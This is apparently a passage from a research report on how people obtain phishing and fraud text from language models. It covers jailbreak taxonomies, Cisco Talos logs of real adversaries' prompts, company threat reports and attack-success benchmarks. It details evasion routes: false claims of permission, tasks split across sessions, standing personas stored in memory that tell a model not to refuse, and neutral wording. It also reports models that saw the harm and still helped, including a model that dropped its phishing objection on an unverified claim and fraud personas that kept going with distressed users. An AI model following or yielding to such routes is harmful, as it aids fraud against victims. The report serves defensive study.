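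Whether a coder can recognise a split request depends on how much of the record they have. A coder who reads the whole bank conversation can see that the parts form one task. If the user had spread the parts over three sessions, three coders who each read one session might all find no technique, and be right about the session they read. If one part came from another company's model, neither provider would hold all the records needed for the label. Coders therefore have to label splitting across sessions or models at the level of a user or a campaign.

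A scheme limited to single turns can also mislead a company choosing a model. *Proprietary problems*, a report by the networking company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The two kinds of test exposed different failures and ranked the models in a different order, so a company that relied on single-turn results might have chosen another model if it had looked at longer conversations.

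### Would two coders agree?

Chen and colleagues' kappa of 0.73 measures agreement only on the screening of papers. Two of them assigned the stages independently and then settled their differences by discussion, so the final labels don't show how often they first disagreed. Giarrusso and colleagues give no figure for agreement between annotators in their main text. Maple and colleagues make it a design requirement that independent annotators give the same prompt the same label. Their strict rules should help annotators agree, but only a test with independent annotators can show how much.

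The most detailed figures for agreement on attack techniques come from a much larger classification. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract attacks from 932 papers and sort them into 507 narrow types. Each type belongs to one of 24 cells in a grid of four targets by six techniques. Two experts independently coded 115 of the attacks. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 attacks that Gemini had sorted.

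| Level of detail | Number of categories | Agreement between two experts | Agreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 | Not reported | 94.5% |
| Target and technique | 24 | 86.1% (kappa 0.84) | 80.5% |
| Specific type of attack | 507 | 70.4% (kappa 0.70) | 63.0% |

These are good results for so many categories, and the experts probably agreed even more often about jailbreaks. Ten of their 16 disagreements about cells concerned the 30 attacks that aimed to extract confidential information or disrupt a service, and only six concerned the other 85 attacks.

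Coders would probably agree less about the bank case than the experts did. The experts labelled attacks already named and described in a paper, whereas someone reading a raw conversation first has to notice the technique. The experts also seem to have started from the label the software proposed, which tends to raise agreement. In 29 of their 34 disagreements about specific types, one expert accepted that label and the other suggested a narrower one. Each attack also went into a single cell, while the bank case combines three techniques.

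The two models agreed on the target but not the technique for 28 attacks. They most often disagreed over whether the technique was persuasion or obfuscation (six attacks), a distinction that matters for phishing, and next most often over direct instructions or obfuscation (five). Iyer and colleagues define a technique by the safeguard it gets past, so persuasion defeats refusal training and obfuscation defeats input filters. But a neutrally worded request might get past both, and a coder often won't know which safeguards were in place.

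Other studies report agreement on different questions. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two annotators judging whether attacks had succeeded reached a kappa of 0.80. In *JailMeter* (2026), three annotators reached 0.86 on a similar question, using 100 responses. The six language models that sorted prompts by topic for *The Art of the Jailbreak* reached at least 0.60 for phishing but only 0.37 for malware. None of these figures shows whether people would agree on the evasion route, so a study could measure success reliably and still attribute it to the wrong technique.

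### Ways of getting phishing text that the schemes omit

Small changes to the bank case would remove it from most of the schemes, even if the user got the same message. For example, the user might drop the claim and ask plainly, and the model might comply. Giarrusso and colleagues would label this "no technique", and Chen and colleagues would place it in their first stage, but a scheme that covers only methods of evasion would have no category for it.

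Plain requests fit poorly into such a scheme. HarmBench, a widely used safety test, includes direct requests among its methods. Iyer and colleagues classify these as instructional attacks, a category for getting around the priority a model gives to some instructions over others, although a plain request doesn't override anything. MLCommons handles this better by testing each request before and after a jailbreak alters it, so the plain request is a baseline and needs no category.

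The user might instead switch to an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. None of the five schemes has a category for this. The omission is reasonable for a company testing its own model, since improving that model wouldn't affect someone who uses a different one. It matters more in a classification of how people obtain phishing text, because switching models may be easier than any of the techniques in the table.

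The schemes also don't cover a user who opens a new account after a ban or spreads the task over several accounts. Maple and colleagues exclude weaknesses in the systems around a model, such as authentication failures. Iyer and colleagues include only attacks that people carry out through the model's input. Both limits make sense for classifying prompts, since the same prompt could come from any account. But account monitoring is also a safeguard, and the schemes have no way to record that someone has evaded it.

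### How academic papers skew the categories

Some gaps in the classifications result from deliberate limits on scope, and others from the papers available to researchers. Chen and colleagues assign 35 studies of phishing generation to a primary stage. Fourteen of the studies concern group context or target information, which make a message fit its reader but need not hide anything from the model. Three concern multi-turn requests, two direct requests, and only one role or framing.

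Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the dialogues in Giarrusso and colleagues' challenge, so the single study in the review doesn't mean that people rarely try role and framing. The review included only technical studies with some substance, such as datasets, prompts or measurements, and researchers have little to publish when a plain request works or a familiar trick works again.

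Iyer and colleagues' larger collection is also skewed, with jailbreaking accounting for 316 of the 507 types. One method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, appears in 376 papers under 29 different names. It uses a model's internal calculations to find strings of text, usually unreadable, that get the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Merging duplicate names helped Iyer and colleagues reduce 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks, but the collection still reflects what researchers chose to study. Greedy Coordinate Gradient's frequent appearance in papers is not evidence that anyone uses it to write phishing emails.

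Iyer and colleagues collected their papers from a database that publishes no formal criteria for inclusion. They argue that any resulting bias would strengthen their finding that some areas are understudied, because the database would overrepresent popular subjects. But that bias seems to weaken the finding, since neglected subjects would have received more study than the database suggests. They are more convincing when they warn that the number of types in an area reflects research attention, not danger. They also relied less on the collected papers by adding 106 types that none of those papers mentioned, drawing on other security literature and on reasoning about possible threats.

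A classification scheme can be useful despite gaps, and both Chen and colleagues and Maple and colleagues acknowledge the gaps in theirs. A company that wants to know whether an update made its model more resistant to single-prompt jailbreaks needs stable categories, but it doesn't need a category for people who switch to another model.

Trying to include every attack can also make labels less informative. Sixty of Iyer and colleagues' types are catch-alls that each hold at least ten different techniques, and the largest holds 126 attacks. A coder who uses one of these labels records very little about how the attack works.

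An incomplete scheme is misleading if readers treat its categories as the full range of ways to get phishing text. In the bank case, an investigator would do better to record the claim, the split request and the rewording separately than to choose one label. The record should also include which models and accounts the user had, and whether the model would have granted a plain request.

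## Which routes do real adversaries take?

Much of the evidence about how real adversaries use language models comes from the companies that ban their accounts. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published more direct evidence in an analysis of prompts that adversaries had typed. Coding assistants that run on a user's own computer keep logs of each session, and some adversaries had accidentally exposed theirs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

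### What the prompt logs contain

Talos found that adversaries in the logs usually just told the model that the work was allowed, and the model complied. Talos saw this across models and platforms, and found no sophisticated encoding in the logs. It identified four main ways adversaries got around refusals.

| Route | What adversaries did | Why the safeguard missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed permission | Said they owned the system in question, or were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws | The work would be legitimate if the claim were true, and the model often asked for no proof |
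| Task decomposition | Spread risky work over several sessions and files | Each part looked harmless |
| Standing persona | Saved a professional identity and a blanket approval in files that the assistant reads in every session | The approval was already in place whenever a new request arrived |
| Neutral wording | Used ordinary verbs instead of openly offensive ones in instructions to automated agents | The request no longer resembled an attack |

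Claims of ownership were among the most common routes in the logs. The general classifications of jailbreaks have a different emphasis, and most of them treat encoding as a separate family.

In one fraud case, a probably Russian-speaking adversary used a standing persona. They wrote into the assistant's permanent memory that they were a penetration tester, that every target was approved in advance, and that the model should not refuse or question their intentions. Their main project was a chatbot that was meant to cheat people out of money, mostly cryptocurrency, and was instructed never to admit to being an AI. Talos considers this persona more durable than a jailbreak in a single prompt, because the adversary doesn't have to repeat the claim in each session. It is also harder to classify, because someone who read only the conversation would see a plain request and miss the claim stored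 in a separate file.

Adversaries also combined routes. The operators of one attack platform divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents, so that no agent was given the whole objective. They reportedly also worded the agents' instructions neutrally. Talos found little or no sign that a model had objected.

The logs do contain refusals, including one of a clear phishing request. A Portuguese-speaking operator with 64 sessions asked for a human-resources-themed form that would collect people's passwords. The model identified the request as phishing and refused. In other sessions, the same operator claimed to own a website and got help with password attacks. One possible reason is that the form's content revealed the deception, whereas the legality of testing a website depends on who owns it, which the model couldn't verify.

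Some refusals came after the model had already helped. In one case, it delivered a working version of software for flooding websites with traffic before it began to object strongly.

### A bulk-mail operation and one unverified claim

The case closest to phishing text is a bulk-mail operation that Talos reconstructed from five sessions with a coding assistant. The operator had tens of millions of email addresses and wanted to know which still worked. The system sent each address a harmless-looking notice about an account on a social website, and treated delivery as a sign that the mailbox was active. An invisible image in each message recorded when the recipient opened it.

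When the operator asked whether this was legal, the model first gave a good answer, distinguishing a company tidying its own subscriber list from one writing to strangers. Many of the addresses came from an unrelated business whose customers had never signed up for the website, so a notice about "their account" implied a relationship that might not exist. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator argued about American law on commercial email, the model conceded part of the argument but kept its main objection, that the law still prohibits deceptive headers.

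Next the operator claimed, without evidence, that the addresses belonged to some 50 million former users of the website. The model reversed its assessment and wrote that the subject lines were accurate and that "the ethical question evaporates". But the datasets carried the names of other companies and products. The model explained this away by suggesting that staff had chosen those names for batches of exported data. The operator had never said so, and elsewhere had described the datasets as separate audiences from third parties.

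The model had recognised the problem, but a new claim led it to conclude that the problem had gone away, so this isn't quite the enforcement gap. It was reasonable to consider the claim, which would have answered much of the objection if true. The error was to accept it despite contradictory evidence already in the project. The model could have noticed the contradiction from the dataset names it already had, without verifying anybody's identity.

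Talos found further reasons for doubt in public sources. Between 2009 and 2011, people had complained that the same website collected its users' email passwords and sent invitations to everyone in their address books. Talos links the 2026 operation to the company behind the original site.

The assistant then drafted a four-message campaign for a mobile game, built around a political rivalry in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Some drafts contained unsupported claims about how many people had already joined. The logs show that the assistant wrote these messages but not that the operator sent them.

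The operator had more trouble delivering the mail than getting past the model's objections. The digital signatures that let a mail service check a sender's domain failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually limited how much of the operation's mail it accepted. The operator understood email well but programming poorly, and many of the sessions consist of the assistant fixing its own mistakes.

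### How far the logs can be generalised

Few of the recovered cases concern phishing. The logs come largely from coding tools, and a criminal who wants a phishing email can use an ordinary chatbot in a browser, which would leave no such log. Claiming permission may also be especially convenient for technical work, where bug bounties and authorised tests are common. The equivalent for phishing would be claiming to run a staff training exercise, and Talos describes no such case.

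The sample also consists of people who made mistakes. More careful adversaries may use more elaborate methods, which would explain why encoding is missing. However, Talos judged some of the exposed adversaries to be highly skilled, so inexperience alone can't explain their simple methods, which may have been sufficient for their purposes.

Talos presents selected cases without counting how many requests the models refused, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. It also couldn't always tell whether a person hunting for flaws had permission, so some of the claims that models accepted may have been true. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support professional security researchers.

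A larger dataset has some of the same weaknesses. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and matched their activity to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. The most common family of techniques was developing tools for attacks, which 69% of the accounts attempted. Phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year.

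That fall is poor evidence that criminals are losing interest in model-written phishing. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough recorded detail to match to the catalogue, and 80% of them had misused Anthropic's coding tool. They also limited the study to accounts banned under the cyber sections of the company's policy. The policy treats phishing as fraud, so an account that only wrote fraudulent emails might not have qualified.

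### What the model companies report about refusals

Threat reports from the companies cover phishing and fraud better than the Talos logs do. But each company chooses which cases to publish and can report only the misuse it detects. Anthropic says its latest cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical ones.

OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" in the cyber operations it had disrupted. The adversaries generally made requests that looked innocent and probably used the results for harmful purposes elsewhere. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone" and gives the examples of translation, editing code and building a website, which could be harmless or abusive depending on the context.

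The same publication describes accounts that did obtain phishing drafts. Korean-language users, whose activity overlapped with a campaign against diplomatic missions in South Korea, drafted emails that appeared to come from government bodies or financial companies, often about cryptocurrency. The accounts mentioned earlier that drafted emails to academic and industry contacts belonged to a Chinese-language group, which wrote as invented academics, industry figures and conference organisers. Its members then asked for small changes to the drafts, such as a different tone, regional vocabulary or the name of an institution, but left implausible contact details in the signatures.

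Both findings can be true if the requests for these drafts didn't look malicious. A polite conference invitation gives a model little reason to refuse. This explanation seems less likely for a message posing as a government agency. OpenAI doesn't publish the prompts, so readers can't tell whether those users disguised their requests or the model complied with plain ones.

The closest figure to a refusal rate comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. It covers an Iranian adversary who used free accounts to develop malicious software and password-stealing pages aimed at people inside Iran. The model refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The adversary also split the project into ordinary web-development tasks, and the safeguards worked less consistently when these came in later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate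 for those sessions, so the size of the difference is unknown. The requests were also for pages and code rather than phishing emails, which are easier to write and may be harder to recognise.

A dating fraud in the same publication used role-play on a much larger scale. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps advertised as entirely human, although about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio hired real people for tasks the model couldn't do, such as live video calls, which helped convince users that the rest was genuine.

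The studio put the role-play in the system prompt, which looked like the set-up for a legitimate companion app, and no single exchange revealed that the studio was deceiving its customers to make money. The model stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, and in most of them it seems to have had too little information to recognise the deception. In a few, including some where the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, the model identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued anyway. Those few exchanges are examples of the enforcement gap in a real fraud.

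Google has described an adversary who asked a model for weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. When the model refused, they claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition and got useful information. They kept using this story over the following weeks, including to support phishing. A safeguard that judges each conversation separately would miss this history, though the provider's account records could contain it.

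An adversary can also get help with phishing without asking for a message. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described adversaries who had models map the departments and outside suppliers of large companies, concentrating on finance, security and human resources. A convincing email to the right person in accounts depends on this kind of research, but a salesperson might ask for it too. Google also reports that adversaries use expert personas and invented scenarios, though its examples are about finding software flaws.

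Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) lists similar methods. Adversaries claim a trusted role or assign one to the model, rephrase their requests, and spread instructions over several interactions. Microsoft doesn't say how often models refuse. In one of its examples, North Korean workers who had obtained remote jobs under false identities asked models to help them answer emails from colleagues. This involved no evasion in the usual sense, because any employee might type the same request and the only deception was about who was sending the reply.

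Some operations have automated most of the work around the message. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to research and register web addresses, set up mail servers, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions for these workflows. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that security companies associate with the Russian state. It says the targets included Ukrainian and other European government bodies, but gives no figure for how often the AI refused.

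### Scam compounds and translation

Organised fraud in Southeast Asia often operates from compounds where criminal groups force captive workers to deceive people online. In 2025, former workers from such compounds told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT in their work. OpenAI's investigations support this. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in or around the Cambodian border city of Poipet, that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated police officers to demand payment of fake fines.

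Some users in the network kept records of workers' debts and the fines deducted from their pay. Others translated discussions of immigration status, and some conversations referred to detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI couldn't establish any individual's circumstances. Still, the person requesting a fraudulent message may be acting under threat, and a ban or a warning would then have little effect on the people running the scheme.

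Many of these networks' requests are for translation. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers groups that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and says that most of their interactions with ChatGPT were fairly simple tasks of this kind. One group invented a conversation among investors of varying experience, then had the model translate it from Chinese all at once. The scammers posted the result in a group chat so that a newcomer would think they had joined an active group of successful traders. Other scammers pasted in a victim's message and asked for a reply in the voice of a fictional investment adviser.

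Translation fits poorly into the usual list of evasion routes. The scammer has already written the pretext and only needs the model to translate it. A single affectionate message or a remark about gold prices may contain nothing objectionable, and refusing to translate such messages would affect many honest people. The closest category in Chen and colleagues' scheme is rewriting.

Other requests were much less discreet. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young Indonesian men, using an automated chatbot alongside human workers who used ChatGPT. Its staff had the model compile daily reports that estimated how much money they could take from each victim in a final payment. A few users who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's accounts of this operation and the Poipet network don't describe any refusals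 of requests for scam messages. OpenAI's 2025 statement about consistent refusals was about cyber operations, and without reported refusals in these two cases, it is hard to extend to fraud.

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. This is the company's own upper estimate. It compares numbers of uses, and one successful scam message can do more harm than several correct warnings prevent.

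### Adversaries who avoid the guardrails

An adversary who meets a refusal can change the model instead of the request. Talos recorded a Spanish-speaking adversary who was looking for flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The adversary spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored model, one built or altered not to refuse, and the work went quickly. The refusals delayed the adversary but didn't prevent the attacks.

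In an earlier article, Cisco Talos explained why not all criminals use uncensored models. These models generally run on the user's own computer, and the larger ones, which tend to give better results, need more powerful hardware. This requirement matters less for phishing than for attack software, because a smaller model may be enough to write an email.

Criminals also sell services that they advertise as unrestricted models, and some of these are scams. The seller of FraudGPT, for example, promised buyers millions of sample phishing emails and tools for building fake pages and checking stolen cards. Researchers from Talos negotiated for access and received a username and password that didn't work. The seller then asked them for cryptocurrency to pay for software that would supposedly get them past the login page. Talos concluded there was no working product, and several other would-be customers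 reported losing money in the same way.

According to Talos, the hardware requirements and the frequency of such frauds have led many criminals back to mainstream models, where they face guardrails again. The recovered logs are consistent with this, since most of the adversaries in them used well-known commercial assistants. But logs from commercial tools would show this pattern regardless of what other criminals were doing. Google reported in November 2025 that it had identified several tools designed to support phishing and that the underground market had matured, so it would be wrong to assume that every offer is fraudulent.

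Resellers of mainstream models can be just as dishonest. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude. The group sent customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole the customers' Anthropic login details for resale. A buyer who tried to test a jailbreak on Claude this way would have learned only how the substitute model responded.

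Other adversaries use mainstream models but evade the account controls. Google reports that some use automated systems to register accounts in bulk and rotate through them, which gives them anonymous access to paid services. Anthropic found criminals using access keys stolen from its customers, so the activity appeared under those customers' names. Both methods make it harder for a provider to connect a series of requests or keep a banned user out, but they don't change how readily the model refuses a phishing request.

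Some operations use several providers at once. The dating studio used Claude for its personas, a small model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to edit pictures. The Chinese-language phishing group that OpenAI banned had looked into automating its work with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, although OpenAI couldn't confirm that the group went ahead. Each company would see only its own part of such an operation, and none would see work done with a model run on a private computer. Threat reports therefore can't show what share of adversaries avoid guarded models altogether.

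### How much malicious email do models write?

Counting the emails that reach inboxes avoids this blind spot, because the count includes phishing text from any model. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion email phishing threats in the first three months of 2026. That total doesn't separate messages written by models from the rest, and emails aren't labeled by how they were written, so researchers have to estimate their share from the text.

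The most careful estimate comes from *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Hao and colleagues, Internet Measurement Conference, 2025), which studied emails that the security company Barracuda had identified as malicious or unwanted between February 2022 and April 2025. The researchers checked their detection methods against messages sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written. They estimated that by April 2025 models had written about 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise, in which the sender poses as a colleague, manager or supplier, usually to obtain a payment.

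The lower figure is more relevant to phishing, since spam includes a lot of ordinary advertising. Business email compromise tends to rely on short messages, which a fraudster can write without help. Short messages also give a detector less text to judge, so the count may have missed some that were written by a model.

Security vendors have published much higher numbers. KnowBe4 reported in 2025 that 82.6% of the phishing emails it had analysed showed some use of AI. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because "some use of AI" is a looser standard than a model having written the message, and the companies' customers receive different mail. But KnowBe4 sells training against phishing, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and its figure lacks the check that Hao and colleagues got by using emails from before ChatGPT. Their estimate is now more than a year and a half old, though,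 and the share was still rising when their data ended.

These percentages don't measure how often adversaries get past a refusal. A criminal may have produced the model-written text in an email by using a jailbreak, asking plainly, translating an old message or running an uncensored model at home, and the text looks much the same in each case.

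## How often do safeguards fail, and does the text deceive people?

Researchers measure how often a model's safeguards fail by sending it adversarial requests and calculating the attack success rate, which is the share of those requests that yield prohibited content, as judged by a stated rule. A success means only that the model produced the text. To find out whether the text deceives anyone, researchers have to send it to people.

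### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate depends heavily on how many attempts each request gets. If every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent chance of p = 10% of getting past the model's safeguards, about 65% of people who try ten times would succeed at least once.

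The result changes if some requests succeed more often than others. Suppose one request in ten always succeeds and the others never do. The average is still 10%, but trying each request ten times doesn't raise it. Real models probably fall between these two extremes, so calculating a ten-attempt rate from a single-attempt rate requires data on individual requests.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison with this flaw. One jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%, but the first sampled 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, while the second sampled only one. A request that has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

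Chouldechova and colleagues then tried the 160 forbidden questions from Chu and colleagues' comparison on Llama 2 7B, an old open-weight model, without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 answers to each question, with settings that made the answers vary a lot, and got at least one prohibited answer to 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original comparison had reached 88% on the same model. The two tests used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of a jailbreak may come from asking repeatedly.

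The judge, usually another language model, also affects the result. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured success rate is

tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that each answer harmfully half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured rates of harmful answers can still be 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge labels as harmful 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones from one model, but 76% and 16% from the other. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't ensure a fair comparison between models.

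Some tests also include questions that aren't clearly forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten questions about political activities in Chu and colleagues' set clearly violated OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Chu and colleagues found success rates from 31% to 52% without a jailbreak, depending on the model. These rates therefore partly reflect the choice of questions rather than weak safeguards.

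### The loss of safety under attack

MLCommons' resilience gap separates the effect of an attack from a model's ordinary failures:

resilience gap = safety score in normal use − safety score under attack

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 open-weight models on 1,200 harmful prompts in 12 categories and on altered versions of the same prompts. The average safety score, which is the share of answers that the judge finds acceptable, fell from 79.89% on the original prompts to 60.07% on the altered ones. Phishing has no category of its own, but for non-violent crimes, the category closest to fraud, the score fell from 82.26% to 59.99%.

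A model can have a small gap and still be unsafe. Sexual content had the smallest gap of any category, 6.41 points, but also the lowest score under attack, 52.87%, because the models did badly even without an attack. The average also gives every attack technique equal weight, although two had a large effect and one had almost none. It therefore understates how well an adversary would do if they knew which techniques work.

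The judge is the weakest part of this test. On a set of 921 items altered with all the attack techniques, it passed 17.1% of harmful answers and flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. Goel and colleagues say that this is less accurate than they would accept in a full release, but that the signal is stable enough for grading models. The absolute figures are much less reliable. Under attack, the judge flagged 39.93% of answers. If its measured error rates applied exactly, the true share of harmful answers would be

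α = (0.3993 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297) ≈ 0.19

or about 19% instead of 40%. The same error rates can't have applied in normal use. The judge flagged only 20.11% of answers there, fewer than the 29.7% it would have flagged if every answer had been harmless. It evidently makes different errors on ordinary and altered prompts, so part of the 20-point gap may come from the judge and not from the models.

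### Phishing requests to six leading models

In November 2025, Heiding and Lermen published results from a test specifically of phishing on six models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. Each model received 40 requests, for a total of 240. The requests fell into four categories of ten: openly malicious requests, requests presented as academic research, blunt requests with no context, and requests claiming that the model's safety filters were off. People wrote the initial examples, and another model produced variations on them.

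Compliance varied widely among the six models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help, while each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one category. Heiding and Lermen consider that level of protection inadequate because a user can easily rerun a request or change it slightly.

With only ten requests per category, these rates are imprecise. At 95% confidence, seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%, and no successes with a rate of up to 28%. The real uncertainty is larger, because variations on the same few examples tend to succeed or fail together. The results are therefore enough to distinguish a model that nearly always refuses from one that nearly always complies, but not to rank models more finely.

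Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash served as an automated judge, classifying whether the tested model had produced phishing content in response to each request. Heiding and Lermen don't report the judge's error rate. The blunt requests didn't state a criminal purpose, so some of the messages could have been legitimate ones from a relative or a public agency. The judge may have counted some of these as jailbreaks when the model had only answered an ambiguous request.

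The test also used single requests, and longer conversations can give very different results. In Cisco's test of 15 closed models, described earlier, moving from single prompts to conversations changed the attack success rate by between -35 and +55 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Recognising phishing and writing it anyway

*GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Doddipatla, 2026) credits a 2024 study by Roy and colleagues with the first systematic evidence that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude could produce working phishing emails and fake websites without adversarial prompting. The models in that study are now obsolete, so its results are weak evidence of how often today's models refuse such requests.

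Mishra and colleagues tested whether open-weight models recognise the phishing requests they fulfil. They built a set of 70,015 prompts, about half of them phishing requests, covering around 42 scenarios for websites, emails, text messages and phone calls. Five open-weight models labelled every prompt as phishing or legitimate, and the majority vote set the final label. Eight models, including those five, then received 800 of the prompts as ordinary requests, 200 for each channel. The researchers ran the models on their own computer, without a provider's filters or monitoring.

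The table shows the five models that were tested on both tasks. The first column of figures gives the share of phishing prompts that each model labelled correctly, and the other columns give attack success rates.

| Model | Labelled as phishing | Website | Email | Text message | Phone call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 2.5% | 4% | 33.5% | 19.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.0% | 35% | 45.5% | 48% | 75% |
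| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.0% | 64.5% | 79.5% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| Phi-3 14B | 99.2% | 82% | 89% | 82% | 91.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 98.9% | 68.5% | 85.5% | 44.5% | 77.5% |

Judging by the table, the enforcement gap was common. Phi-3 missed only 0.8% of phishing prompts when it was asked to label them, yet it produced usable phishing text for 89% of the email prompts. If the 800 prompts resemble the full set, Phi-3 must have recognised at least 88% of those email requests as phishing and fulfilled them anyway.

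This evidence has some weaknesses. The labelling instructions told the models to answer "phishing" whenever they were unsure, which makes them look better at recognising phishing than they would be in ordinary use. Llama 3.1 wrongly labelled 26% of legitimate prompts as phishing, and Phi-3 21%. Each model also helped set the majority label that the researchers used to score it. But over-labelling can't explain the result for Qwen 2.5, which wrongly labelled only 5.8% of legitimate prompts and still complied with most phishing requests.

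A model that can correctly identify phishing prompts when asked may not check for phishing when asked to write. The enforcement gap could therefore come from failing to apply this ability, rather than from assessing the harm and complying anyway. In either case, a developer who tests only whether a model can identify phishing will overestimate its safety.

Mishra and colleagues say that 2,889 prompts (only 4% of the total) failed to get a majority of at least three votes out of five, and that experts labelled them. But five yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so either some votes were missing or the researchers used a stricter rule than the one they state.

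In Mishra and colleagues' results, the success rate averaged over the eight models was 67% for phone scripts, 61% for emails, 57% for text messages and 50% for websites. These figures support their conclusion that phone scripts are the easiest phishing text to obtain, but not their conclusion that text messages are the hardest. Text messages were the most successful channel for two of the models.

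A low success rate for websites may also mainly reflect a model's limited ability rather than its safeguards. DeepSeek-R1 8B responded to 53.5% of the website prompts but produced a usable page for only 13%. Building a working page is harder than writing an email, and a small model can fail at it without refusing. An attack success rate counts both refusals and unusable pages as failed attacks, so a weak model can look safer than it is.

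As a remedy, Mishra and colleagues trained five small classifiers to screen prompts before they reach the model. On prompts held back from training, they were between 95.5% and 98.3% accurate. They would probably do worse with real users. GPT-4o mini wrote the phishing prompts for websites, emails and text messages, while Grok wrote the legitimate ones, so a classifier could have learned to tell the two models' styles apart. Phishing also made up half the test prompts, far more than an ordinary service would see. If one request in a thousand were phishing and the best classifier erred equally often on phishing and legitimate requests, it would block about 18 legitimate requests for every phishing request it caught.

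### What is known about the models of late 2026

The detailed phishing results above come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Developers have published safety results for newer models, usually in a system card, the document that accompanies a release, but these results are much less specific about fraud. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests, such as requests to commit fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when working as an agent. OpenAI gave no rates, so the comparison doesn't show how often either model helps a fraudster.

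OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement may not carry over to phishing, because a request for attack code often looks technical and dangerous, while a request for a phishing email can look like office correspondence. If every attempt had the same independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time.

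Newer models aren't always safer. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5, and it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its behaviour on claude.ai, Anthropic's website, so it could be less safe in another company's product that lacks them. These results cover harmful requests in general, not phishing specifically.

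A near-perfect score can also be uninformative. In the system card for its earlier ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said that its standard test of prohibited requests had become "relatively saturated" and no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. Recent models refused almost everything in the test, which shows progress on plain requests but not how well safeguards work when someone disguises the purpose.

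Independent testers have concentrated on subjects more dangerous than phishing. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) tested four leading models on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, but published no result for fraud or phishing. FAR.AI estimated how much an adversary would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It found one for under $300 in each of two models, but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, where it estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

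Measuring cost avoids some problems with success rates because it accounts for repeated attempts. It would also suit phishing, where adversaries have cheap alternatives. They would not spend $14,000 on an email they could write themselves or get from an open-weight model. A phishing safeguard may drive adversaries elsewhere just by costing them more than those alternatives, though they would still get the email.

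### Do people click?

Heiding and Lermen recruited the 108 older volunteers for their email experiment through two seniors' organisations in California and sent each of them one to three emails. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link. The researchers sent 268 emails in total, so about 4.5% of emails got a click. Their counts for the individual models add up to 269, but the difference is too small to affect the result.

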